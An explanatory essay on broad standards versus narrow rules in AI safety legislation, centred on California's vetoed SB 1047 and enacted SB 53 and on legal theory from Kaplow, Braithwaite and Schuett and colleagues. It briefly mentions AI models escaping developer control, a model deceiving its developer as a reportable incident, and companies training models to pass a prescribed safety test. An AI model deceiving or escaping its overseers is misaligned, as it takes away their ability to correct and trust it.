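# Broad standards versus narrow rules in drafting AI safety legislation

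## What separates a broad standard from a narrow rule?

AI safety legislation aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking a power grid, or escaping its developer's control. Since 2024, several American state legislatures and the European Union have written such laws, many of them for the few companies that build the most capable models. Legislators must decide how much to settle in the text of the law. They can require companies to take reasonable care and leave what that means to be decided later, or they can specify what a company must do and by when.

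Legal scholars usually explain the difference between standards and rules with driving laws, where "drive safely" is a standard and "do not exceed 55 miles an hour" is a rule. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) defines a rule as a fixed legal result that follows from one or more triggering facts, so a driver who went faster than the limit broke the law. Under a standard, someone must judge the whole situation. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards, when it applies the standard to what happened.

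A broad standard is a legal duty stated as a goal or general test, and someone decides what it requires case by case after the law has passed. A narrow rule is a legal duty whose content the lawmaker fixes in advance, such as a deadline, a numerical threshold or a list of items to publish. Writers on regulation often use "principle" for what lawyers call a "standard". *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to regulate advanced AI, does this.

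Montana once had a speed law of the "drive safely" kind, and *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) describes how it worked. In March 1996 a patrolman followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for eight miles at a steady 85 miles an hour, on a dry road with almost no traffic, and ticketed him for driving faster than was "reasonable and proper". Two juries convicted him. On appeal, the state's attorney general could not name a speed that would have been lawful there. He agreed that about 190 officers each applied their own judgment. When a judge asked how fast someone could safely drive a new car on a clear day without breaking the law, he answered that it depends. The Montana Supreme Court struck the clause down as too vague.

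The Montana statute listed traffic, brakes, vehicle weight, the grade and width of the road, its surface and the view ahead, but it was still a standard because it did not specify how to weigh those factors against each other. Kaplow likewise distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. The case does not prove that courts will reject standards, since the judges applied a test for criminal statutes and left in place Montana's offences of careless and reckless driving, which are also standards. Montana now combines the two forms. According to *Montana's Speeding Laws and Ticket Penalties*, the state has numerical limits (80 miles an hour on most interstate highways) and also requires drivers to go no faster than conditions make reasonable.

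Two California clauses show the same contrast in AI law. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, would have required a developer to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against catastrophic harm (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024, final text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and bills). Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA).

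A compliance officer can put a 15-day deadline in a calendar but can't do the same with reasonable care, because the appropriate safeguards for a new model depend on what the model turns out to be able to do. Applying the deadline still takes some judgment. One kind of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and someone has to decide what counts as material before they can tell whether the deadline applies. For this reason, Schuett and colleagues place each requirement separately on a spectrum from standards to rules. They think calling a whole regulatory regime specific or general is an oversimplification.

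### Three choices inside "broad versus narrow"

People who call an AI bill too broad may object to its scope, meaning which companies, systems and harms it reaches. They may object that it is imprecise, because its duties are standards and they would prefer rules. Or they may object to the type of duty it imposes. A conduct duty requires a company to act safely or to refrain from something, such as releasing a dangerous model. A disclosure duty requires it only to publish or report information, so a company can fully comply by publishing an assessment of its own model, even an alarming one.

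These choices are independent of one another. A law could cover every employer that uses software to sort job applications and require only a notice on a website. Another could cover five companies and hold them to a duty of care, a conduct duty written as a broad standard, which requires them to act as a reasonable person or company would to prevent foreseeable harm. Both laws are "broad" in ordinary speech, but the first is broad in whom it covers and the second in what it requires.

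The duty of care is also much older than AI. In its analysis of SB 1047, the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited the section of the state's Civil Code on "ordinary care", which is the basis of negligence suits over any kind of accident. A bill that requires reasonable care from AI developers therefore uses a familiar test, but there is no body of past cases about AI models from which a company could learn what counts as reasonable.

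### Frontier models and training compute

Both California bills concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models among the most advanced of their time. A company could not tell from the phrase "among the most advanced" whether a law applied to it, so legislators have looked for something to measure. Most have chosen training compute, the total calculation used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Each is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have decimal places.

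California's compute threshold, above which the law applies, is 10^26 operations. SB 1047 also regulated computing clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running nonstop at its theoretical maximum, would take between eleven and twelve days to reach the threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" above a lower threshold of 10^25 operations.

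*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the reasons for using a training compute threshold. Capabilities tend to rise with training compute. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts, so they know early whether the law will cover a model, and others can check it. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and a fixed threshold may miss dangerous models once developers learn to get the same capabilities from less compute.

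A scope clause can be either a standard or a rule. The *Legal Considerations* paper recounts that the version of SB 1047 passed by the state Senate in May 2024 also covered any model that "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as one trained on 10^26 operations in 2024. This part of the definition was a standard. The final version replaced it with a dollar figure, so numbers determined the bill's scope, while its central duty was still to take reasonable care.

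| | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (2025, signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: models | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, plus costly modified versions of such models | Over 10^26 operations, counting later modifications by the developer |
| Scope: companies | Developers of those models; some duties for operators of large computing clusters | Developers of those models; the heavier duties only for those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
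| Scope: harms | Chiefly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Precision | A broad standard at the centre, with narrow rules around it, such as incident reports within 72 hours | Narrow rules on what to publish and when; no set level of safety |
| Type of duty | Conduct, with disclosure in support | Disclosure, plus a duty to follow the company's own safety framework |

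SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047 are similar in scope, and both are narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, nevertheless describes the 2025 law as taking a "narrower approach", which is fair as a description of the types of duty it imposes. SB 53 does not ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and it does not require a shutdown mechanism or a yearly third-party audit (a check by an outside body of whether the developer meets its duties). But the explainer also lists the move from a 72-hour to a 15-day reporting deadline among the changes. Both deadlines are narrow rules about disclosure. The 15-day deadline is more lenient, but how strict a duty is does not determine whether it is a standard or a rule.

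### Who fills in a standard

Someone eventually has to decide what reasonable care means for a company about to release a model. SB 1047 would have divided that decision among courts, a state agency, standards bodies and the companies themselves.

Each developer first had to write a safety framework describing how it would assess and limit catastrophic risk. (The bill called this a "safety and security protocol"; SB 53 calls it a "frontier AI framework".) The framework had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. In effect, the legislature set a standard and required each company to turn it into rules for itself. Developers also had to consider industry best practice and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that publishes technical standards. By 2027, California's Government Operations Agency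 was to begin issuing yearly guidance that made the duties more specific and was consistent with NIST's.

If the attorney general sued, a court would have had the last word. The bill gave judges four things to consider:

- the quality of the company's safety framework
- how faithfully the company had followed it
- whether it was better or worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models
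- how rigorously the company had investigated and managed the risks

All four factors were "relevant but not conclusive". Much like Montana's drivers, defendants would have had a list of factors with no weights, but they would have been large companies with lawyers, facing civil penalties.

Schuett and colleagues hold that a principle gets its content when the regulated company interprets it and acts, which is earlier than in Kaplow's account. Both accounts fit SB 1047, under which a company would have guessed what reasonable care required and a court might later have ruled that the guess was wrong.

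Under SB 53, the company still writes its own framework, but courts don't judge whether it was good enough. A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased models against theft and uses outside assessors. The law sets no minimum for any of them. The developer must then comply with what it wrote, so this disclosure law also regulates conduct, but only as strictly as the developer's own framework does. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

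The words "due care" do appear in SB 53, but in the legislature's opening findings, where they express a hope and create no obligation. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and while SB 53 was pending, his office stressed that it would impose no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. So SB 53 is precise about dates and headings but leaves the substance largely open, although people commonly call it a narrow law.

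Detail can also come in layers. Schuett and colleagues distinguish legislation, the regulations that agencies issue under it, and voluntary standards from technical bodies, each more specific than the last. In the EU, these technical standards carry legal weight because authorities presume that a company complies with the law if it follows a standard from an officially appointed body. A statute full of broad standards may therefore lead to many detailed rules some years later, which a comparison of statutes alone would miss.

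### How a state bill becomes law

In nearly every American state, a bill must pass two chambers in identical form and then go to the governor. Each of these stages is a chance to amend it, and an amendment can change a bill's scope, its precision or its type of duty without changing the other two. California's SB 53 took a typical path. Wiener introduced it on 7 January 2025, and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records that it passed the Senate on 28 May and the Assembly, the lower house, on 12 September. Because the Assembly had changed the text, the Senate had to vote again, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that it agreed the next day by 29 votes to 8. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. A year earlier, SB 1047 had gone through the same stages, passing the Senate in May and the Assembly in August before returning to the Senate and then going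 to Newsom, as Fortune (2024) reported.

A California governor can sign a bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. The governor has 12 or 30 days to decide, depending on the season, according to the California Department of General Services. A vetoed bill goes back to the legislature with the governor's objections. Two-thirds of both chambers can override the veto, but the California Globe reports that the legislature has not done so since 1979. Opponents who lose the vote in both chambers can therefore still try to persuade the governor, whose published objections can shape the next year's bill.

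New York's governor can also agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes a second bill changing it, known as a chapter amendment. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that these changes can be substantial. The law that companies must obey can therefore differ a good deal from the text legislators first voted for.

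## When does legal theory favour a standard, and when a rule?

The best-known theory about this choice comes from economics and compares costs. Ehrlich and Posner (1974) set out an early version in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, and Kaplow developed it in his 1992 article. A rule takes more work to write because lawmakers have to find out in advance what people ought to do. With a standard, lawmakers can leave much of that work undone, but everyone who has to obey it must work out what it requires, and so must a court if there is a dispute.

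Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, uses water pollution as an example. A legislature can list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, or it can forbid the release of hazardous substances and let courts decide later which ones those are. Someone has to study the chemicals either way. The government does this once if it writes a list, but otherwise each factory may have to do it, and then a court may do it again. Which approach costs less overall therefore depends largely on how often people will apply the law.

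Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs 10 to draft and 0.1 per application, while a standard costs 2 to draft and 1 per application. After n applications, the rule has cost 10 + 0.1n and the standard 2 + n. These are equal when 0.9n = 8, so the rule becomes cheaper after about 9 applications. If the legislature has to redraft the rule twice, at 10 each time, its total drafting cost rises to 30 and the break-even point to about 31 applications.

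| Applications | Standard | Rule, drafted once | Rule, drafted three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 10.5 | 30.5 |
| 10 | 12 | 11 | 31 |
| 30 | 32 | 13 | 33 |
| 40 | 42 | 14 | 34 |
| 100 | 102 | 20 | 40 |

An application is any occasion when someone has to work out what the law requires, and few of these occasions are court cases. Drivers apply a speed limit millions of times a day and almost never go to court over it. Rules can also improve behaviour because, in Kaplow's account, people are more likely to do what the law requires when they can easily find out what that is.

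### Few developers and fast change

Frontier AI technology changes quickly, which favours a standard because rules go out of date. The small number of companies would also favour a standard if it meant few occasions to apply the law, but each company may make several decisions a year that the law governs, such as whether a new model is safe to release. If five companies each make four such decisions a year, the law is applied 20 times a year. With the numbers above, a rule that never changed would then pay for itself in less than six months.

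How long the rule lasts matters more. Suppose the legislature has to redraft it, at a cost of 10, after every m applications. In the long run the rule costs 10/m + 0.1 per application and the standard costs about 1, so the rule is cheaper only if m is more than about 11. At 20 applications a year, it has to last nearly seven months. A rule rewritten once a year costs less than the standard (0.6 against 1 per application), but one rewritten every six months costs more (1.1 against 1). California's SB 53 took almost nine months to go from introduction to signature. At that pace, a statutory rule that stays useful for only six months would be out of date before its replacement passed.

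The choice between a rule and a standard can therefore differ from one clause to the next. A 15-day deadline for reporting incidents will probably suit the models of 2030 about as well as those of 2025, but a clause naming a particular test of models' knowledge of biological weapons could become useless within months, for instance if every new model got full marks.

The invented numbers leave out some things that matter for AI. Applying a standard to a frontier model would take expert work and might cost far more than 1, which favours a rule. But a good rule may be impossible to write if nobody yet knows which safeguards work. A standard leaves that problem to the developer, who usually knows more about the model than a legislator does. Five developers might then duplicate each other's research, but that would waste much less effort than a million drivers each working out a safe speed.

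Frontier developers are also unusually likely to study the law that applies to them. Kaplow points out that most drivers will ignore a complicated set of rules on where trucks may carry hazardous materials, while people who regularly haul such materials will learn them. AI companies with large legal departments are like the hauliers. They will pay for advice about a vague duty if enough money depends on it, so it matters less for them that rules are easier to understand.

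A standard can get cheaper with use, because courts generally follow earlier rulings. If the first case costs 1 and resolves the question, so that each later application costs only 0.1, the standard in the example costs 2.9 + 0.1n and the rule always costs more. This understates the standard's cost, since the first court would have to do much of the research that the legislature avoided. The saving also depends on somebody suing and the case ending in a judgment. There are few possible defendants in frontier AI and big companies often settle, so "reasonable care" could go undefined for years.

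Official guidance can fill that gap sooner. Kaplow argues that if everyone expects judges to rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, the standard works almost like a rule that incorporates the study. He focuses on how much people can know in advance, regardless of the statute's wording. SB 1047 would have required a California agency to issue yearly guidance, which could have had this effect on the bill's duty of reasonable care.

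### Bad fit, evasion and trust

A law can be easy to apply and still produce the wrong result. A 55 mile an hour limit prohibits a careful driver from going faster on an empty road but allows another to do 50 in thick fog. Lawyers call the first error over-inclusion and the second under-inclusion. Compute thresholds can produce both errors too.

Kaplow disputes the common assumption that standards avoid these errors because a judge can consider everything. Tax codes distinguish far more situations than a jury would if asked only what a fair tax payment was, and nobody commissions many expert studies for an ordinary negligence case with modest stakes. A standard fits the facts closely only if somebody pays to examine them in detail. In a lawsuit over a catastrophe caused by an AI model, somebody probably would, so the assumption is more reasonable there than in a dispute about a dented car.

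Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, gave other reasons for caution about rules in *Problems With Rules* (1995). Rules become outdated as circumstances change. People can comply with a rule while doing something equally harmful that it doesn't cover. And when a rule gives absurd results, officials may quietly bend it, exercising discretion that the public can't see. Sunstein did not conclude that standards are always better, since rules also restrain biased officials and help people plan.

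Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel scandal as an example of companies gaming rules. Volkswagen programmed cars to run cleanly during official emissions tests and to pollute much more on the road. An AI company could do something similar, without secret software, by training a model to do well on the exact safety test a law prescribed. Under a general duty to make the model safe, a good score on that test would be useful evidence but would not by itself prove that the company had complied.

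Courts can do little about an outdated rule. *Rules and Reversibility*, a law review article, argues that the more precisely a legislature words a rule, the less room judges have to adjust it and the less reason they have to ask whether it still suits current conditions. Some legislatures word rules precisely to stop judges from reopening that question. This protects a good rule from a hostile court, but only the legislature can then fix a rule that turns out to be bad.

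Rules are supposed to give people certainty. John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, argued in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that they do so only where the regulated activity is simple and stable and doesn't involve too much money. In complex, changing fields with large economic interests, he thought principles would often give more certainty, because every new rule creates boundaries and exceptions that well-paid lawyers look for ways to exploit.

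Part of Braithwaite's evidence came from nursing homes. American inspectors had hundreds of specific rules to check, while Australian inspectors had 31 broad standards, yet the Australians agreed with one another more consistently about whether a home complied. No inspector could check hundreds of rules in one visit, so each American inspector tended to concentrate on a different few. Frontier AI fits his description of a complex and changing field. The Australian result, though, came from inspectors who visited many similar homes and talked to each other about what they saw. A regulator supervising five AI companies, each building different models, would find it harder to build that shared understanding.

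Braithwaite preferred a binding principle with non-binding rules under it. A company that follows the published rules can be fairly confident that it complies. A company that finds a better method may use it, but has to show that the method serves the principle as well as the rules do. A company that exploits a gap in the rules can still be found in violation, because the principle is binding.

Britain's Financial Services Authority relied heavily on principles in the 2000s, including one on treating customers fairly. In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008), Julia Black, a British scholar of financial regulation, argued that this approach can build trust between regulators and companies but also needs trust to start. A company has to believe that the regulator won't use hindsight to punish a sensible reading of a principle. The regulator has to believe that the company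 is trying to achieve the principle's purpose, and needs staff skilled enough to notice when it isn't. Heavy punishment scares companies into asking for detailed instructions, which turn the principles back into rules. If there is too little enforcement, companies stop taking the principles seriously.

Britain's principles-based approach to financial regulation did not prevent bank failures in the financial crisis. Hector Sants, chief executive of the Financial Services Authority, said in 2009 that a principles-based approach does not work with people who have no principles. Britain's failure doesn't show that detailed rules would have done better, because the crisis was worldwide and countries with more detailed rules had bank failures too. But it does support Black's point that principles need competent and determined supervisors.

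### Principles first, rules later

The most detailed application of this theory to frontier AI is the study by Schuett and colleagues. They begin by asking how specific a requirement should be at most, and propose four questions for deciding. Their assumptions about the industry supply the answers:

| Question | A specific rule fits better if | Their view of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| How well do people understand the risks? | They understand them well | Poorly, and the risks change quickly |
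| Is it clear what behaviour would reduce the risks? | It is clear | Often not, since many safety practices are new |
| How important is legal certainty? | It is very important | Less important, since developers can handle uncertainty |
| Do the companies' incentives match the public interest? | They don't match | They don't match |

Three of the four answers favour principles. The last favours rules, because a company whose interests differ from the public's may interpret a principle in its own favour. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose that regulators and outside parties closely monitor how companies interpret the principles.

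They also ask whether the legislature, a regulator or a body that writes technical standards should turn a principle into something more specific. They ask which of these has the expertise, which can update a requirement quickly, whose incentives fit the purpose of the law, and whether those higher up can supervise those lower down. In frontier AI, most of the expertise is inside the companies, which also hold private information about what their models can do and how well their safeguards work.

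Schuett and colleagues then test this approach on nine safety practices that the British government described before its 2023 summit on AI safety. One is a "responsible capability scaling policy", roughly a safety framework. In such a policy, a company names the capabilities that would call for more protection, describes that protection, and commits to test for the capabilities and to pause if it can't provide the protection. Schuett and colleagues think the law should require a policy and describe its purpose and main parts, but should not yet fix the danger levels or prescribe the tests. When they wrote in 2024, there were no established best practices for testing dangerous capabilities, and experts disagreed widely about which safeguards a given capability called for.

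Writing detailed rules takes experience with the hazard, as laboratory safety shows. American biosafety guidance sorts biological agents into levels and sets containment measures for each, including where to put the hand-washing sinks. It can be that exact because scientists have long experience of how infections spread in laboratories. Nobody has comparable experience of how an AI model might escape its developer's control.

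Schuett and colleagues still want the law to include some specific requirements. They suggest that the requirements for scaling policies be at least as detailed as the voluntary commitments that 16 AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and they say that some others could be rules from the start. Overall, they recommend that governments initially require companies to follow high-level principles, closely oversee how they do so, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. As companies and regulators learn which practices work, more requirements should probably become rules.

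Regulation can also move from specific rules to broad principles. American nuclear regulators started with specific requirements for power plants. They moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had proved burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point out that, unlike AI, nuclear technology was first developed by the American military, so the early regulators knew more about it than the industry did. The nuclear case suggests that detailed rules can be wrong even when experts write them.

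*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a similar approach for Britain, with a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. The British government had promised in 2024 to regulate frontier AI development but had not yet done so when the paper was written. The paper should not count as independent support, because its three authors are from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Schuett's research centre, and one of them, Markus Anderljung, also co-wrote the 2024 study.

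### Objections to starting with principles

Weak regulators are the most serious problem for this plan. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and information but are better placed to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules. That is plausible up to a point. A regulator that reads five safety frameworks can see that one company tests much less than the others and ask why, without knowing the ideal test. But if all five companies have overlooked the same danger, comparing them won't reveal it. The regulator needs its own understanding of the risk to decide whether the best of the five is good enough.

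If that expertise never develops, companies decide for themselves what the principles mean, and Schuett and colleagues themselves say that companies have the wrong incentives. A crude rule might then be safer than a well-chosen principle. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who rejects their assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules.

The plan also leaves companies unsure what the law requires. Schuett and colleagues note that principles can lead companies to do too much or too little, depending on their attitude to risk. This is awkward for safety law, because a cautious developer may overspend on compliance while a reckless one interprets the same words leniently. The plan assumes that companies can live with this uncertainty, which is more plausible for large ones. A developer with over $500 million in yearly revenue can hire lawyers and negotiate with a regulator, while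 a small firm may give up a useful product. A broad standard is therefore easier to defend when the law covers only large developers.

A standard is also harder to enforce than a rule. A regulator needs only two dates to show that a company missed a 15-day deadline, but to show that the company took too little care, it has to establish what a careful company would have done, against a defendant that can afford its own experts and knows the model better. If the case comes only after a disaster, the company may not have enough money to pay for the harm, and the prospect of a lawsuit will have deterred it less.

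Schuett and colleagues' proposal is more demanding than a statute that requires reasonable care and is enforced only when somebody sues, because it needs people to examine what companies are doing before anything goes wrong. SB 53 resembles the proposal in leaving the substance of the safety framework to the company, but it sets no minimum that officials could use to reject a weak one.

Narrow rules can make a broad duty easier to enforce. A regulator would struggle to judge whether a company took reasonable care with a model without knowing which tests the company ran and what the results were. A rule requiring companies to keep those results and hand them over on request would provide this evidence, and a legislature could write it before anyone agreed on which tests were best.

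## Why did California's governor veto SB 1047?

SB 1047 applied its duty of care, and the narrow rules around it, to developers of "covered models", those above the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), also covered companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million.

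Probably no model then in use reached the bill's compute threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, put the most advanced models of the time at roughly a tenth of it. According to a CalMatters transcript, Wiener told a hearing that the bill was about models that, as far as anyone knew, did not yet exist.

The bill required developers to guard against "critical harm". This included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The list ended with a broad standard, "other grave harms" of comparable severity. The definition excluded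 harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

### What developers would have had to do

Some duties began before training. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, and to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of every copy of the model it controlled. This duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, which mattered to open-source developers because they publish their models for anyone to run and modify and cannot shut down those copies.

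Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond testing and legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

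From 2026, the bill would also have required each developer to get a yearly third-party audit of its compliance and publish the auditor's report with any secrets blacked out. A senior executive would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance and send it to the attorney general. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on independent AI audits.

The attorney general could sue over any violation, but a developer could be fined only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum was $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages, or seek an injunction (a court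 order to do or stop doing something) before any harm had happened.

### How the bill changed before it passed

Early versions of the bill created a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' yearly certificates of compliance and advise the attorney general. They also let a developer skip most of the duties by certifying that a model had no hazardous capabilities. The developer had to decide this before training the model, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

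The Assembly committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it in June 2024, so every covered model became subject to the full set of duties. The committee also made third-party audits compulsory and replaced an instruction to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a ban. After complaints from the Chamber and open-source developers, it limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

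Most of the softening came in August. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024), a San Francisco company that builds frontier models, offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it substantially. It objected mainly that the state would judge safety measures before any harm had occurred, when nobody knew which measures worked. It wanted developers to write their own frameworks and face liability if a poor framework contributed to a catastrophe. Wiener accepted some of its requests in the amendments of 15 August.

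| Subject | Before August | Final bill | What Anthropic requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, under a nine-member board | No Division; the existing agency could only raise the compute threshold |
| Yearly certificate | Under penalty of perjury | A signed statement, with no mention of perjury | Remove "perjury" |
| Central test | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", with four factors for judges | After a catastrophe, use the framework's quality to judge "reasonable care" |
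| Fines on developers | Possible without harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Before harm, act only on missing or ignored frameworks, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks |
| Fine-tuned models | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, and over $10 million | $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
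| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Required | Required | Remove them |

Others besides Anthropic made these requests. Writing for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin said that people had worried about the overhead of a new agency, and he described the $10 million line as protection for open-source developers. Abolishing the Division changed less than it might seem, because its three most important tasks moved to the Government Operations Agency: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and making rules for auditors.

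The perjury clause had alarmed startups. Critics claimed that a developer could go to prison for a mistake about a model's safety. An honest mistake would not have been perjury, which requires a person to state something they know to be false. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* treats the claim that the Division could jail developers as hyperbole. Calvin noted that existing law on giving false documents to public agencies still applied after the clause was removed.

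The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" made the developer's duty less demanding, but the duty remained a broad standard rather than a narrow rule. Under the earlier wording, a developer's framework had to give reasonable assurance that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk. Under the final wording, a developer that took reasonable care would have complied even if it missed some danger. Calvin explained the change by saying that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. Brookings judged that the new test was probably less rigorous but more predictable, because courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years.

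In a second letter, dated 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway" between the original and the company's own proposal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. He was still uneasy about allowing injunctions before any harm had occurred, and about requiring auditors to check compliance with a duty as open-ended as reasonable care.

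### Votes, supporters and opponents

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, as LegiScan's *CA SB1047* records. After the August amendments, the Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). The Senate agreed to the amended text the next day by 30 to 9, in FastDemocracy's record. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the amendments had made the bill milder. In the Assembly, seven Democrats voted against the bill and two Republicans voted for it. The 48 votes were six short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

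The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill. Its supporters included the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies. According to CalMatters (2024), Wiener argued that the bill would put into law the safety testing that companies had already promised President Biden and other governments.

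Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Several trade associations and investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also opposed it, as did at least nine Democratic members of Congress from California, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi.

Industry critics disagreed on whether the bill was too vague or too specific. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, called the bill's incident reporting duty vague. It also objected to the duty itself, arguing that liability for misuse should fall on the user who intended harm, not the developer. In its August letter, Anthropic described the required safety frameworks as flexible and left to the companies, but when it endorsed SB 53 a year later, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued SB 1047.

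### What the governor objected to

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, he mainly criticised the bill's scope (Newsom, 2024). He thought regulation should depend on the risk an AI system poses, whereas SB 1047 covered systems based on their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security".

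The text of the bill supports the governor on this point. The Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute threshold every year from 2027, but not the $100 million cost threshold. If a $5 million model trained on biological data proved able to help design a virus, the legislature would have had to pass another law to cover it. The Assembly committee had pointed out in June that the cost threshold might need such a change.

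Newsom also objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He was objecting partly to the bill's scope, since he wanted the law to depend on how people use a model, and partly to its duties, which he considered too strict for harmless uses.

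That criticism fits the bill's narrow rules better than its broad standard. A developer whose model could do little more than summarise emails would have needed few safeguards to show reasonable care. But the developer would still have needed a safety framework, a shutdown capability and a yearly audit, because those rules applied to every covered model. The exemption that the committee removed in June would have freed developers of harmless models from most of these requirements.

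Supporters could answer that a frontier model has no fixed list of functions. The same model that summarises emails may also help someone attack a power grid, and criminals do not disclose such uses. A law based only on intended uses would miss much of the misuse that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. As for stringency, *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a commentary on the veto message by thezvi, who supported the bill, described most of the required safeguards as having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

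Newsom did not mention reasonable care or complain that the bill was too vague for companies to tell what it required. He did not reject conduct duties in principle either, since he wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face "severe consequences". He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he disagreed with people who thought the state had no role in regulating risks to national security.

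The governor's call for a law that keeps pace with the technology is, if anything, an argument for a standard such as the bill's duty of reasonable care. He praised the national security guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was developing, but SB 1047 already required developers to consider that institute's guidance.

Newsom had a stronger case when he complained that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis", apparently meaning evidence about how AI capabilities were developing. The Assembly committee had conceded that models above 10^26 operations might prove completely harmless. But the bill would have provided some of the missing evidence by requiring developers to test their models and keep the results.

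Newsom's objections to the compute threshold are consistent, because a threshold can both miss dangerous small models and catch harmless uses of large ones. His remedy is harder to reconcile with the rest of his veto message. If the law covered any model that posed a serious risk, it would reach small companies and university laboratories, and somebody would have to examine a great many models to find the risky ones. That would put a heavier burden on the innovation he wanted to protect. He did not propose a test for deciding which small models to regulate.

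### Did reasonable care already apply?

Supporters also argued that the bill's central duty, to take reasonable care, was not extreme because ordinary negligence law already imposed it. Calvin called reasonable care the most common standard in existing liability law, and Anthropic's July letter described the bill as mostly a way of "strengthening and clarifying" that law. If they were right, a developer that feared the duty of care in SB 1047 already had reason to fear a lawsuit without the bill.

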